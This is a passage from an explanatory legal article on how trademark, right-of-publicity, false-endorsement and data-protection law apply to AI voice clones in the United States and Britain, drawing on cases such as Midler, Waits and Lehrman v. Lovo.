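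The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further and applied the test to Bad Spaniels, a dog toy that looks like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey, because the toy made a joke. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). It held that the *Rogers* test does not apply when a defendant uses someone else's mark as a trademark for its own goods, even if the use is also funny or critical. Justice Elena Kagan contrasted a film character who mispronounces the name of his Louis Vuitton suitcase with a luggage maker that sells bags under a slightly altered LV logo. Courts can still apply the *Rogers* test to the film, but they must apply the ordinary confusion test to the luggage maker.

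The decision is narrow, and the justices took no position on whether the *Rogers* test is ever correct. They also said that humor can weigh against a finding of confusion, because people seldom think a company is mocking itself. But a successful parody needs a clear contrast with its target. A human impressionist creates some contrast by exaggerating the voice, but a good clone doesn't, so the script has to make the joke obvious.

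Lower courts have since had to work out what counts as using a mark as a trademark. In a dispute over the name "Punchbowl", the Ninth Circuit (2024) accepted that a defendant who uses a mark as a trademark loses the shortcut, even if the mark is expressive. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Expressive Works*, using the mark "at least in part" as a trademark is enough.

Maren Wade, the performer behind "Confessions of a Showgirl", has sued Swift over the title *The Life of a Showgirl*. Swift's defense relies on the *Rogers* test, and Wade's side argues that the Jack Daniel's decision rules it out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift ‘Showgirl’ Case Turns on Free Speech, Judge Says*. The law professor Lisa Ramsey, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s IP Savvy Becomes a Liability in ‘Showgirl’ Suit*, thinks that Swift's application to register the title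 essentially blocks the free-speech argument. The application makes it awkward for Swift to deny that she uses the title as a trademark.

Lady Gaga did better in December 2025, when a judge refused to stop her selling clothes marked "Mayhem", the title of her album, while a surf company's lawsuit continued (Bloomberg Government, *Lady Gaga Beats Bid to Ban ‘Mayhem’ Merch in Trademark Suit*, 2025). The National Law Review points out that she, unlike Swift, had not applied to register her title. People who make voice clones face the same risk. A comedian who uses Swift's greeting as the brand for a show, or tries to register it, loses much of the protection that using it in a single joke would have.

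### Dilution, the claim for famous marks

The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution, without proving that anyone was likely to be confused or that the goods are related. Dilution can occur through blurring, which weakens the link between the mark and a single source, or tarnishment, which harms the mark's reputation.

A dilution claim requires the mark itself to be famous, meaning that the general public across the United States widely recognizes it as a sign of who provides the goods or services. Swift is famous, but her greeting probably isn't famous as a mark, since many people know of it only from news about the application. Her name is a much better candidate, and a clone that says "Taylor Swift" uses the name. A podcaster with a devoted audience has no dilution claim, because fame within a niche isn't enough.

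Congress excluded news reporting, noncommercial use and fair use, including parody and criticism, from dilution claims. The parody exclusion does not apply when the defendant uses the mark to brand its own goods, and the Supreme Court held that a joke does not make a use noncommercial. When the dog toy case went back to the trial court, the judge found in January 2025 that buyers were unlikely to be confused but that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation. Someone who sells a product under a cloned greeting could therefore lose even if buyers are unlikely to be confused, as long as the mark is famous.

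### Five invented cases

These cases assume that the US office has registered "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" for the services in the application.

| What the clone does | Likely result under the registered mark | Step that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a cookware advertisement with the greeting | Infringement | Confusion about endorsement |
| Reads the same advertisement without the greeting | No infringement | Similarity to the mark |
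| Sings a new song labeled as a fan work | No infringement | Defense for expressive works |
| Says the greeting in a satirical sketch | No infringement | Defense for expressive works |
| Opens a political message with the greeting | Probably no infringement, but less certain if a campaign uses it to raise money | Use in trade |

The cookware advertisement resembles a real scam from January 2024, in which fake advertisements used a cloned Swift to offer Le Creuset pots. Her claim is weakest on relatedness, because the registration covers entertainment, not pans. But the greeting leads listeners to think that Swift is speaking, and the rest of the advertisement leads them to think that she recommends the product. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), law professor Rebecca Tushnet suggests that a celebrity's identity in an advertisement works as a mark for endorsement services,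 which would make the two sides' offerings much more closely related. The *Rogers* test would not help the seller, because an ordinary advertisement for pans is not an artistic work. Small print might not help much either. The Bad Spaniels toy had a tag disclaiming any connection with Jack Daniel's, and the trial judge still found confusion likely when first deciding the case. Swift's biggest problem would probably be finding the seller.

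If the seller cuts the greeting and starts with the recommendation, many listeners will still believe that Swift approved the pans. She might well win a false endorsement claim, which doesn't require a registered trademark. To win a claim for infringement of the registered mark, she would have to persuade a court that the advertisement resembles the registered recording even though the two have no words in common.

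For the third case, suppose a fan writes a song, has a model sing it in Swift's voice and uploads it as "AI fan song, not by Taylor Swift". The voice is part of the song and obviously relevant to it, and the label makes it hard to argue that the track explicitly misleads anyone. Advertising revenue wouldn't necessarily remove the defense, since the judge in Lady Gaga's case rejected the argument that her clothing lost protection because its main purpose was to make money. The result could easily change if the fan listed Swift as the performer or opened the track with her greeting. Either would present Swift as the source of the recording, and her application covers streaming music.

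In the satirical sketch, a cloned Swift says "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and announces an album made up entirely of trademark applications. The Ninth Circuit's *Hara v. Netflix* (2025) is a useful precedent. The drag performer Vicky Vox sued Netflix over a ten-second scene in the animated series *Q-Force* in which a silent character allegedly had her likeness. Friends and fans had told her they were confused about her connection with the show, but she lost because nothing in the show presented her as its source and the character was there to set up a joke. The decision also covered a teaser that used the scene, so a comedy program could probably use its Swift sketch in a trailer. The legal risk would be much greater if the program were titled "Hey, It's Taylor Swift" and its producers sold mugs under that name.

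The political message may fool more people than the cookware advertisement, and the consequences may be worse. Lim includes false political messages among the dangers that Swift's filings seem to address. But the Lanham Act covers goods, services and commercial activities, and a plain request to vote for someone offers none of these. Courts sometimes treat political organizing as a service. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against a breakaway group because it had used the name "United We Stand America" to identify itself as the original movement. A campaign that plays the clone to collect donations is therefore more exposed to a trademark claim than a supporter who posts it online. But even the campaign would be using the greeting to fake an endorsement, not to name itself, so the precedent gives Swift only limited help.

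A news program could play any of these clips in a report about voice cloning. The program would be using the greeting to refer to Swift or to the fake, and viewers would have no reason to think she sponsored the report.

### Does the mark include the voice?

Josh Gerben and the three Reed Smith lawyers would disagree most clearly about the cookware advertisement without the greeting. They would also disagree about the fan song, since Gerben's argument covers anything made with Swift's voice, although he would still have to overcome the defense for expressive works. This dispute doesn't affect the other three cases, because the clone says the greeting in each of them.

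Gerben's best argument is that Swift applied to register a recording, not a text. If only the words counted, a sound mark would protect no more than a word mark for "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", and there would be little reason to have both. He also says in Gerben Law's *Josh Gerben Answers NYT Dealbook’s Questions About Taylor Swift’s New Trademark Filings* that the offending sound "doesn't even have to be an identical copy". If people believe the advertisement because of the voice, it seems odd that a seller could avoid infringing by deleting four words and keeping the voice. The British lawyer Jenkins (2026) also thinks the filings could help Swift challenge content that sounds confusingly like her. But she says registering the whole singing voice would be much trickier, which is a reason for doubt about the fan song.

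Reed Smith lawyers, writing in Bloomberg Government, point out that the registration covers a phrase for certain services, so a clone that avoids the phrase will usually fall outside it. Their example is a fake Swift who endorses a product without saying anything close to "Hey, it's Taylor". They don't cite an authority, but the Lovo opinion discusses a case that supports them. Babe Ruth's daughters, who had registered his name as a trademark for paper goods, sued a publisher that put three photographs of him in a baseball calendar. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the registration did not give them rights in every picture of Ruth. In an earlier case, a court had accepted that a particular image of Elvis Presley, in a jumpsuit and singing into a microphone, could work as a mark, but it refused to extend this to his likeness in general. Swift's greeting seems comparable to that image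 of Elvis, so trademark rights in it probably don't extend to her voice in general.

Notice is also a problem, because a trademark register is supposed to let people find out what others have already claimed. In 1999 another appeals court refused to let a fragrance company register "Living xxxx Flavors", where "xxxx" could be the name of any plant, because nobody could search for all the versions. A mark that covered anything Swift might say would have far more versions to search for.

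The judge in the Lovo case also worried that if a voice were itself a trademark, an established actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. Gerben could reply that someone who clones a voice copies it on purpose. But trademark infringement doesn't require intent, so a court would need a new rule to block claims against newcomers who sound similar by chance.

The narrower view is more likely to win under current law. A survey might prove that the voice in the second cookware advertisement misleads people into thinking Swift endorsed it, but that wouldn't show that her registration covers her voice. Music Business Worldwide's *AI and Protecting a Celebrity’s voice through Trademark* treats the question as open but notes that courts have refused to stretch trademarks over a whole persona. Swift's company would be wise to choose a small variation on the greeting as its first test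 case. Matthew McConaughey may have an even better test case, because his registration describes the pitch of each syllable. If a clone said "okay, okay, okay" with the same rise and fall, a court could extend his mark a little without giving him control over everything said in his voice.

### What a narrow registration still adds

Swift could already bring a false endorsement claim in federal court. Registration gives her a second federal claim with an easier first step, because the court would presume that her mark in the greeting itself is valid. That is a real advantage after what happened to Lehrman and Sage. Her trademark rights would also apply nationwide, while publicity rights vary from state to state.

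Registering a trademark affects remedies less than some commentary suggests. Gerben Law expects trademark claims to help Swift get emergency court orders and larger damages. Under a law passed in 2020, if a trademark owner shows that she will probably win, courts presume that waiting would cause irreparable harm, but this applies to unregistered marks too. Registration helps mainly by making it easier to show that she will probably win.

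The Reed Smith lawyers mention statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. These range from $1,000 to $200,000 for each mark and type of goods or services, or up to $2 million if the copying was willful. They are available only against counterfeits, which use a nearly identical mark on goods or services that the registration covers. A fake Swift release that opens with her greeting might qualify, but the cookware advertisement would not. The lawyers also mention registering the mark with US Customs, which can stop counterfeit goods at the border but is not much use against an audio file.

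A registration may be most useful in a takedown letter. Platforms' trademark complaint forms often ask for a registration number, which an employee can check in a few minutes without working out which state's publicity law applies. A platform can also become liable for its users' trademark infringement if it knows about particular infringing items and keeps hosting them, and a letter that identifies the clip makes it hard for the platform to deny knowing about it. The letter works best when the clip contains the registered greeting. When it doesn't, the platform may still remove the clip to avoid an argument, so a registration can have more influence in practice than in court.

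That influence can tempt owners to claim too much, and a recipient of a demand letter who disagrees can sue first. The Bad Spaniels case began when Jack Daniel's sent a letter demanding that the toy company stop selling the toy. The company sued, and the dispute was still in court more than ten years later.

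## How to sue over the voice itself in the United States

If a clone avoids a registered phrase, or imitates someone who never registered one, a lawsuit has to rest on the voice itself. The two main claims are violation of the right of publicity under state law and false endorsement under the Lanham Act. In the leading voice cases for both, well-known singers sued advertisers who had hired human impersonators. People who aren't famous usually have to rely on state statutes instead.

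### Bette Midler and the car commercial

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford, each with a different hit song from the seventies. It wanted the original singers but couldn't get them for ten of the songs, so it used soundalikes. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard that the call was about a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to imitate it as closely as possible. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record.

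The agency had a license for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture. The trial judge compared its behavior to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Judge Noonan wrote that to impersonate her voice was "to pirate her identity", and reasoned that the agency would hardly have worked so hard to imitate it if it had no value. Copyright law didn't block her claim, because she was claiming her voice and not the song.

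The rule is much narrower than that sentence. It applies when someone deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. Noonan expressly declined to hold that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. The rule doesn't cover a schoolteacher whose pupils recognize her voice instantly, because she isn't a professional singer and few other people know how she sounds.

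The rule also gives a singer no control over a song. Nancy Sinatra sued Goodyear over a commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" and lost in 1970 because Goodyear had paid the copyright owner for the song. *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (Werbin, 2007) discusses another singer who lost, Astrud Gilberto, whom the public had long identified with "The Girl from Ipanema".

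Midler still had to win at trial, where company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). *Right to Publicity*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, lists her award as $400,000.

### Tom Waits and the corn chips

Three months after the Midler decision, more than 250 radio stations began playing a Doritos commercial with a singer who sounded like Tom Waits. Waits has a raspy voice, and he had said publicly for years that musicians shouldn't do commercials. The ad agency, Tracy-Locke, drew inspiration from his song "Step Right Up", which is a parody of advertising. It hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for ten years and perfected an imitation of his voice.

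The agency knew this was risky. Its musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job, and its producer recorded a safer version with someone else. In a ten-minute call on the day of release, an executive told a lawyer only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music. Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, chose Carter's version after the agency agreed to cover any legal losses.

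A jury found for Waits, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the verdict. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, clarified that the Midler rule protects a voice but not a style, so any singer may sing the blues in a growl. The trial judge had told the jury that reminding people of Waits wasn't enough, and that listeners who knew his voice had to believe he was singing in the commercial. Boochever noted that this instruction added a requirement of actual confusion to the Midler rule, but he didn't decide whether the rule should include it. The requirement would be hard to meet in a case about a mediocre impressionist, but easy in one about a good AI clone.

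The defendants argued that Waits's voice was not "widely known" because only music insiders and a small, loyal group of fans knew him. The court accepted a looser test, under which a large number of people across a relatively large area must know the voice. A less famous plaintiff may still qualify but will usually recover less. The test helps regional performers, but not people whose voices are familiar only to family and coworkers. A podcaster with a big audience could argue that it covers podcasters too, although both decisions concern professional singers.

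The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the misuse of his voice: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for the injury to his feelings and $75,000 for the harm to his goodwill and future earning power. It added $2 million in punitive damages, three quarters of it against the agency. The court upheld the punitive damages because Tracy-Locke's staff knew about the Midler decision and took the risk anyway. Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads* puts the judgment at $2.5 million and says the agency's insurer was to pay it.

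Waits also won on false endorsement, although he didn't compete with Frito-Lay. He had to show that ordinary consumers would probably think he endorsed the chips, and several witnesses said they had thought the voice was his. The jury awarded another $100,000, but the appeals court struck it out because it paid him for his services a second time. The claim still helped him because the Lanham Act allowed the court to make the defendants pay his legal fees.

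These two cases are probably enough to decide a dispute over the cookware advertisement that imitates Taylor Swift's voice but omits her registered greeting. Her voice is distinctive and widely known, and the seller deliberately imitated it to sell pans.

### What the state statutes add

Several states have statutes that don't require the plaintiff to be famous, which makes them more useful to most people than the Midler rule. The statutes differ in whether they cover imitations and noncommercial uses, and in what a plaintiff can recover.

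| Law | Who is covered | Does an imitation count? | Must the use be commercial? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Any individual | Yes, the definition of voice includes a simulation | Not always | Actual damages, the defendant's profits, court orders |
| New York, Civil Rights Law sections 50 and 51 | Any living person | Yes for an AI clone, under the Lovo ruling | Yes, advertising or trade | Damages, extra damages for knowing use, court orders |
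| California, Civil Code section 3344 | Any living person | Not a human imitation; uncertain for a clone | Yes, on products or in advertising and selling | At least $750, profits, punitive damages, court orders, legal fees for the winner |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Any individual | Yes, if a reasonable person would take the replica for the individual | Not for knowingly distributing a digital replica | At least $1,000, or actual damages and profits if higher; possible punitive damages and legal fees |
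| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Anyone whose voiceprint a private organization collects | Not relevant, because the law covers collection | No | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees |

Tennessee has the broadest publicity law. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, has the usual rule against using a person's voice in advertising without permission, but it also makes people liable for publishing a voice that they know the person didn't authorize. Anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission can be liable too. This rule may be hard to use against a general-purpose cloning tool, since the company can say that the tool's primary purpose is to make voices for customers who have permission. The act exempts uses such as news, criticism and parody to the extent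 that the First Amendment protects them.

In New York, a company needs written consent to use anyone's voice for advertising or trade, whether or not the person is famous. The law dates from 1903, when the legislature responded to a ruling by the state's highest court the year before. The court had ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager who wasn't famous and whose portrait a flour company had put on its advertisements without asking. The legislature added voices to the law in the 1990s.

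California's statute applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness", as quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992). It did not cover the imitation of Midler's voice, because Noonan held that Ford's agency had used Hedwig's voice and not Midler's. Midler therefore had to rely on judge-made law.

It is unclear how his reasoning applies to AI. A clone involves no second singer, and the software works from a recording of the plaintiff, so she can argue that the company used her actual voice. The company would reply that the output is new sound that merely resembles her. If the plaintiff wins this argument, an unknown Californian can use the statute against a clone. Otherwise, she has to rely on judge-made law, and the Midler court wrote its rule for well-known singers.

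Illinois has two relevant laws. Since January 2025, its publicity law has barred people from knowingly distributing an unauthorized digital replica, even outside advertising. Its 2008 biometric privacy law requires a private organization to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. The list of numbers that a cloning program extracts from a recording closely resembles a voiceprint, because it captures what distinguishes one speaker from another. But an ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, and a company can argue that its software represents how a person sounds without identifying anyone. Plaintiffs don't have to prove a financial loss under the biometric law, but since a 2024 amendment, each person can generally recover only once from the same company for repeated collection by the same method.

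Some other recent changes are of limited use to a living person. In December 2025 New York strengthened its rules on digital replicas of dead performers. It also passed a law, in force since June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but the term covers only invented people whom nobody would recognize, and audio advertisements are exempt. California's change is more useful. Since January 2026, a defendant who receives a temporary court order under section 3344 must normally stop distributing the material within two business days. Arkansas and Utah extended their publicity laws to AI imitations in 2025.

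### Two working actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the New York voice actors who sued the AI narration company Lovo, are much more like ordinary plaintiffs than Midler or Waits. The opinion in *Lehrman v. Lovo* sets out their allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Anonymous customers approached them on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. One told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only", and another told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear them. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. The customers turned out to be a Lovo employee and, according to the actors, one of its founders.

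In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated by what sounded like Lehrman but was Lovo's "Kyle Snow" voice. They then found that Lovo was also selling a clone of Sage's voice, and sued in May 2024. In July 2025 the judge ruled on whether each claim could continue, not on whether the actors had proved it. Rebecca Tushnet has some reservations about the ruling but calls it "a useful map" in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*.

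| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could be binding limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | The word "voice" includes an AI clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers full commercial rights that it allegedly didn't have |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of the recording itself in promotional presentations |
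| Copyright, training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, cloned speech | Dismissed | New sounds that imitate a recording don't infringe its copyright |
| Copyright, customers' use of the clones | Dismissed | The actors didn't show that any customer had copied their recordings |
| Lanham Act, false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not their brand |
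| Lanham Act, false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

Waits's false endorsement claim was a type of false association claim, the same category as the Lovo actors' claim, but he won and they lost. The Doritos commercial used his voice to suggest that a particular person recommended the chips, whereas Lovo's customers wanted a pleasant voice to read their scripts and got one under a made-up name. The judge accepted that the actors might be well enough known in their trade, but they hadn't shown that people treated their voices mainly as a sign of who had made a recording. Evidence of that usually includes advertising, consumer studies and press coverage, which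 few working actors have.

The most important claim to survive was the one under New York's Civil Rights Law, because it concerns the clones themselves. Lovo argued that because the legislature had written a special section on digital replicas of dead people, the older sections must leave out replicas of the living. The judge disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, and he saw no reason to treat a computer-generated voice differently. Lovo's use of invented names for the voices didn't defeat the claim either. The judge also wrote that Lovo's customers could be liable under the same law, so businesses that buy AI narration have reason to check whose voice it is.

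The actors nearly lost this claim for suing too late. New York gives plaintiffs one year from first publication, whether or not they know about it, and Lovo had been demonstrating Sage's clone since 2020. The judge let the claim continue because a clone keeps producing new speech, and each new publication may restart the one-year period. He could still have ruled for Lovo on the deadline after seeing the evidence. Anyone in New York who finds a clone of their voice should assume that the year has already started.

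The judge thought the actors might easily fix their claim about training, and he left open whether Lovo could defend the copying as fair use. The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo again moved to dismiss, and the judge scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026.

The hearing never took place. Lovo told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 7 on May 27. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing also automatically halts lawsuits against the company. The judge put the case on hold the next day. His order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026), cancels all deadlines until he orders otherwise.

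Lovo listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Those liabilities can't include much for the actors' claims. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the bankruptcy is nonetheless listed as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should expect little or nothing. The actors could ask the bankruptcy court for permission to continue their suit, but a judgment is worth only what the trustee can pay. The two actors may therefore never collect any money from their win, the best-known American ruling for people whose voices have been cloned. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling, because it was made by a single trial judge.

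Other plaintiffs are now pursuing the training question that the Lovo case left unanswered. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta had asked federal judges to throw out lawsuits by book narrators and others, who say the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, an AI music company. They accuse it of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

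### David Greene against Google

Lovo admitted that it had made its clones from the actors' recordings. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, has a harder problem because Google denies copying him. He sued in California in early 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI hosts. Friends and colleagues had contacted him about the resemblance. Google says it based the voice on a professional actor it hired.

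Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on October 29 that a judge had overruled Google's demurrer, which is an argument that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Google must therefore answer the claims, but the judge has not decided whether the voice is Greene's or whether Google did anything wrong.

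The result may depend on how Google made the voice. If it used recordings of Greene, he can argue that it used his actual voice within the meaning of section 3344. If it hired an actor and told him to sound like Greene, the facts would resemble Midler's, and the court would have to decide whether her rule extends from singers to radio hosts. But if the actor's natural voice simply resembles Greene's, Greene should probably lose, even if many of his friends mistook it for his, because the actor is entitled to earn a living with his own voice. Greene will need Google's internal records to find out which of these happened, and he can expect to get them only if his case survives the demurrer.

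### Whether a private person should sue

The first step is to check which state's law applies, which usually depends on where the plaintiff lives. Where people heard the clone can also matter, and New York's statute requires some use within New York. A Tennessean can rely on a statute that explicitly covers simulated voices, and a New Yorker can cite the Lovo ruling. A Californian who isn't well known has to argue that a clone is her actual voice. In a state without a statute, courts may still recognize a claim for taking someone's identity, but the plaintiff might have to pay for the lawsuit that decides whether that claim covers voices.

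Her options also depend on what the clone was for. If a company used it to advertise or sell something, most of these laws could apply. A false endorsement claim is less likely to work, because listeners who don't recognize her voice won't think she is recommending the product. Publicity law often doesn't fit if the clone was a cruel joke or an act of revenge. In January 2024, someone circulated a recording of a Maryland high school principal, Eric Eiswert, apparently making racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that it was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director. Nobody used Eiswert's voice to sell anything, so a better civil claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. Tennessee and Illinois may also allow a publicity claim in such cases.

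The plaintiff also has to find someone to sue, which is easy when a local business runs the advertisement. If whoever made the voice copy is anonymous, the plaintiff can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform or the cloning service, whose account and payment records may reveal a name. This costs money before the main dispute begins, and it may lead only to a false name or a scammer abroad. Suing the platform instead is difficult because federal law protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The law makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has held that it doesn't. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, held in 2021 that it does, in a case that a Philadelphia newscaster brought against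 Facebook over an advertisement with her photograph.

For most people, whether to sue depends on money. Suppose a furniture store in Fresno clones a local podcaster's voice for an advertisement. She would have charged $2,000, and the store made a $3,000 profit from the ad, so she might recover $5,000 under section 3344. If she has a 60 percent chance of winning, her claim is worth $3,000 on average. But under that statute, the loser must pay the winner's legal fees. If each side spends $40,000 on lawyers, she has a 40 percent chance of owing $80,000 for both sides' lawyers, an average cost of $32,000. She would be foolish to file a full lawsuit even with a fairly strong case.

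She should write to the store and ask for her usual fee. If it refuses, California's small claims courts hear claims by individuals for up to $12,500, and the parties generally appear without lawyers, which removes most of the risk. A full lawsuit makes more sense if the store has sold the clone to others, if its messages show that it knew it needed permission, or if she lost a large contract. Illinois's biometric law can also make a lawsuit more worthwhile, because it offers a fixed sum and legal fees, and lawyers can combine many people's claims in a class action. A voice actor whose clone has replaced her in hundreds of projects may have a claim worth pursuing, but she should find out whether the company has insurance before she spends much on it.

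## Which claims exist in Britain, the European Union and other countries

British law has no equivalent of the American right of publicity, so anyone there who objects to a voice clone has to adapt a legal claim meant for something else. Germany and China protect voices more directly, and courts in both have ordered payments to working voice artists over AI clones. The European Union's rules on personal data also help people who aren't famous, although its newer duty to label synthetic audio helps them less than it might seem.

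### The British substitutes

People in Britain don't own their voices, as Edina Harbinja and Andres Guadamuz both told TechRadar. Harbinja lists several claims that might apply instead, and five of them matter most for a voice clone. Only one of the five clearly requires a public reputation, but each of the others covers only some clones.

Passing off protects goodwill, which is the power of a name or reputation to attract customers. The claimant must prove that she has goodwill, that the defendant falsely suggested a connection with her, and that this harmed her or probably will. The racing driver Eddie Irvine established in 2002 that the claim covers false endorsements. The radio station Talksport had edited a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be listening to its programs. He had to show that he had a significant reputation at the time and that a fair number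 of people would think he had endorsed the station. The Court of Appeal set his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for an endorsement.

Guadamuz notes that people have used passing off more for images than for voices. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from running television commercials in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused him a temporary order and never decided whether a voice could support a passing off claim.

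The law firm CMS, in *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026), says passing off is expensive and probably available only to "very famous individuals". That may be a little too pessimistic, because goodwill can be local. If a furniture shop in Leeds cloned the voice of a podcaster who sells advertising to local businesses, her listeners would probably think she was recommending its sofas, and the shop could damage her trade. The Intellectual Property Enterprise Court also has a small claims track for cases worth £10,000 or less, where people don't need a lawyer and risk very little in legal costs. But a nurse who sells nothing under her own name has no goodwill, even if many patients know her voice.

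Performers' rights don't depend on reputation. They cover music, drama, variety acts and readings of literary works, so they would cover an audiobook but probably not an unscripted podcast chat. A performer can object if someone copies a recording of her performance without her consent. If a clone of her voice reads a new script, her claim under these rights has to be that someone copied her recordings to make the clone.

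A performer may not own the rights infringed by a deepfake of her voice. John Enser, a media lawyer at CMS quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), thinks someone who makes a deepfake with an actor's voice has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but the owner might be a film studio. The copying may also have happened abroad. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, the judge found that Stability's image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't retain any of the works used to train it. That finding was specific to the model, and Getty appealed, but a performer would face a similar argument about a voice model.

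A claim for misuse of private information requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court weighs against the defendant's freedom of expression. The claimant doesn't have to be famous, and the information doesn't have to be true. A teacher could have a claim if a clone of her voice seemed to discuss her cancer treatment, but not if it praised a sofa, because that reveals nothing private.

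Defamation is the claim that best fits a malicious fake. The claimant must show that the clip caused serious harm to her reputation, or probably will, and a reputation among neighbors and colleagues is enough. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal whose voice was faked making racist remarks, would have had a strong claim if this had happened in Britain. However, a claimant normally has only a year to sue and can almost never get legal aid.

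An obvious label can also defeat a defamation claim. In 1995 the House of Lords ruled against two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* after a newspaper printed their faces on the bodies of pornographic models. The article made clear that the pictures were fake, and the judges assumed that people read all of it.

The fifth claim, under data protection law, is open to anyone whose voice identifies them. The British rules are still very close to the European ones described below. This claim is the only one of the five that clearly helps in some ordinary cases. If the Leeds shop clones a customer's voice from a voicemail and uses it in a harmless advertisement, she has no goodwill and gave no performance, and the advertisement neither exposes her private life nor damages her reputation. She could still ask what legal basis the shop had for using her recording, though she would probably not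 receive much money.

### What the British government has promised

The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, laid before Parliament on March 18, 2026, largely accepts this criticism. It concludes that existing law does not give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice or access to realistic remedies". Convincing imitations used to be rare and mostly of public figures, so criminal law and the occasional lawsuit could deal with them. The report's examples of how this has changed include "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd that drew more than nine million views and streams before its removal, and a documentary narrated by an unauthorized clone of the actor Stephen Fry's voice. It also describes uses that a careless ban could harm, such as synthetic voices for disabled people and dubbing that keeps an actor's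 own voice.

So far the British government has committed only to exploring options, including stronger commercial protection and a wider personality right. In May, SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) noted that a consultation on digital replicas was due in the summer. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, was still asking when it would start. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. At the end of November the culture department was promising to start the consultation before the end of the year. A consultation only gathers opinions, so a new right is probably more than a year away.

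In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the member of Parliament Chi Onwurah proposed a bill for September 9 that would ban "digital twins" of people without their explicit consent. Her definition covers deepfakes and also seems meant to cover the profiles companies build to predict what someone will buy, so the bill would regulate much more than cloned voices. She planned to use the ten-minute rule, which lets backbenchers make a short speech for a new law. This is a good way to get publicity, but very few bills introduced this way pass.

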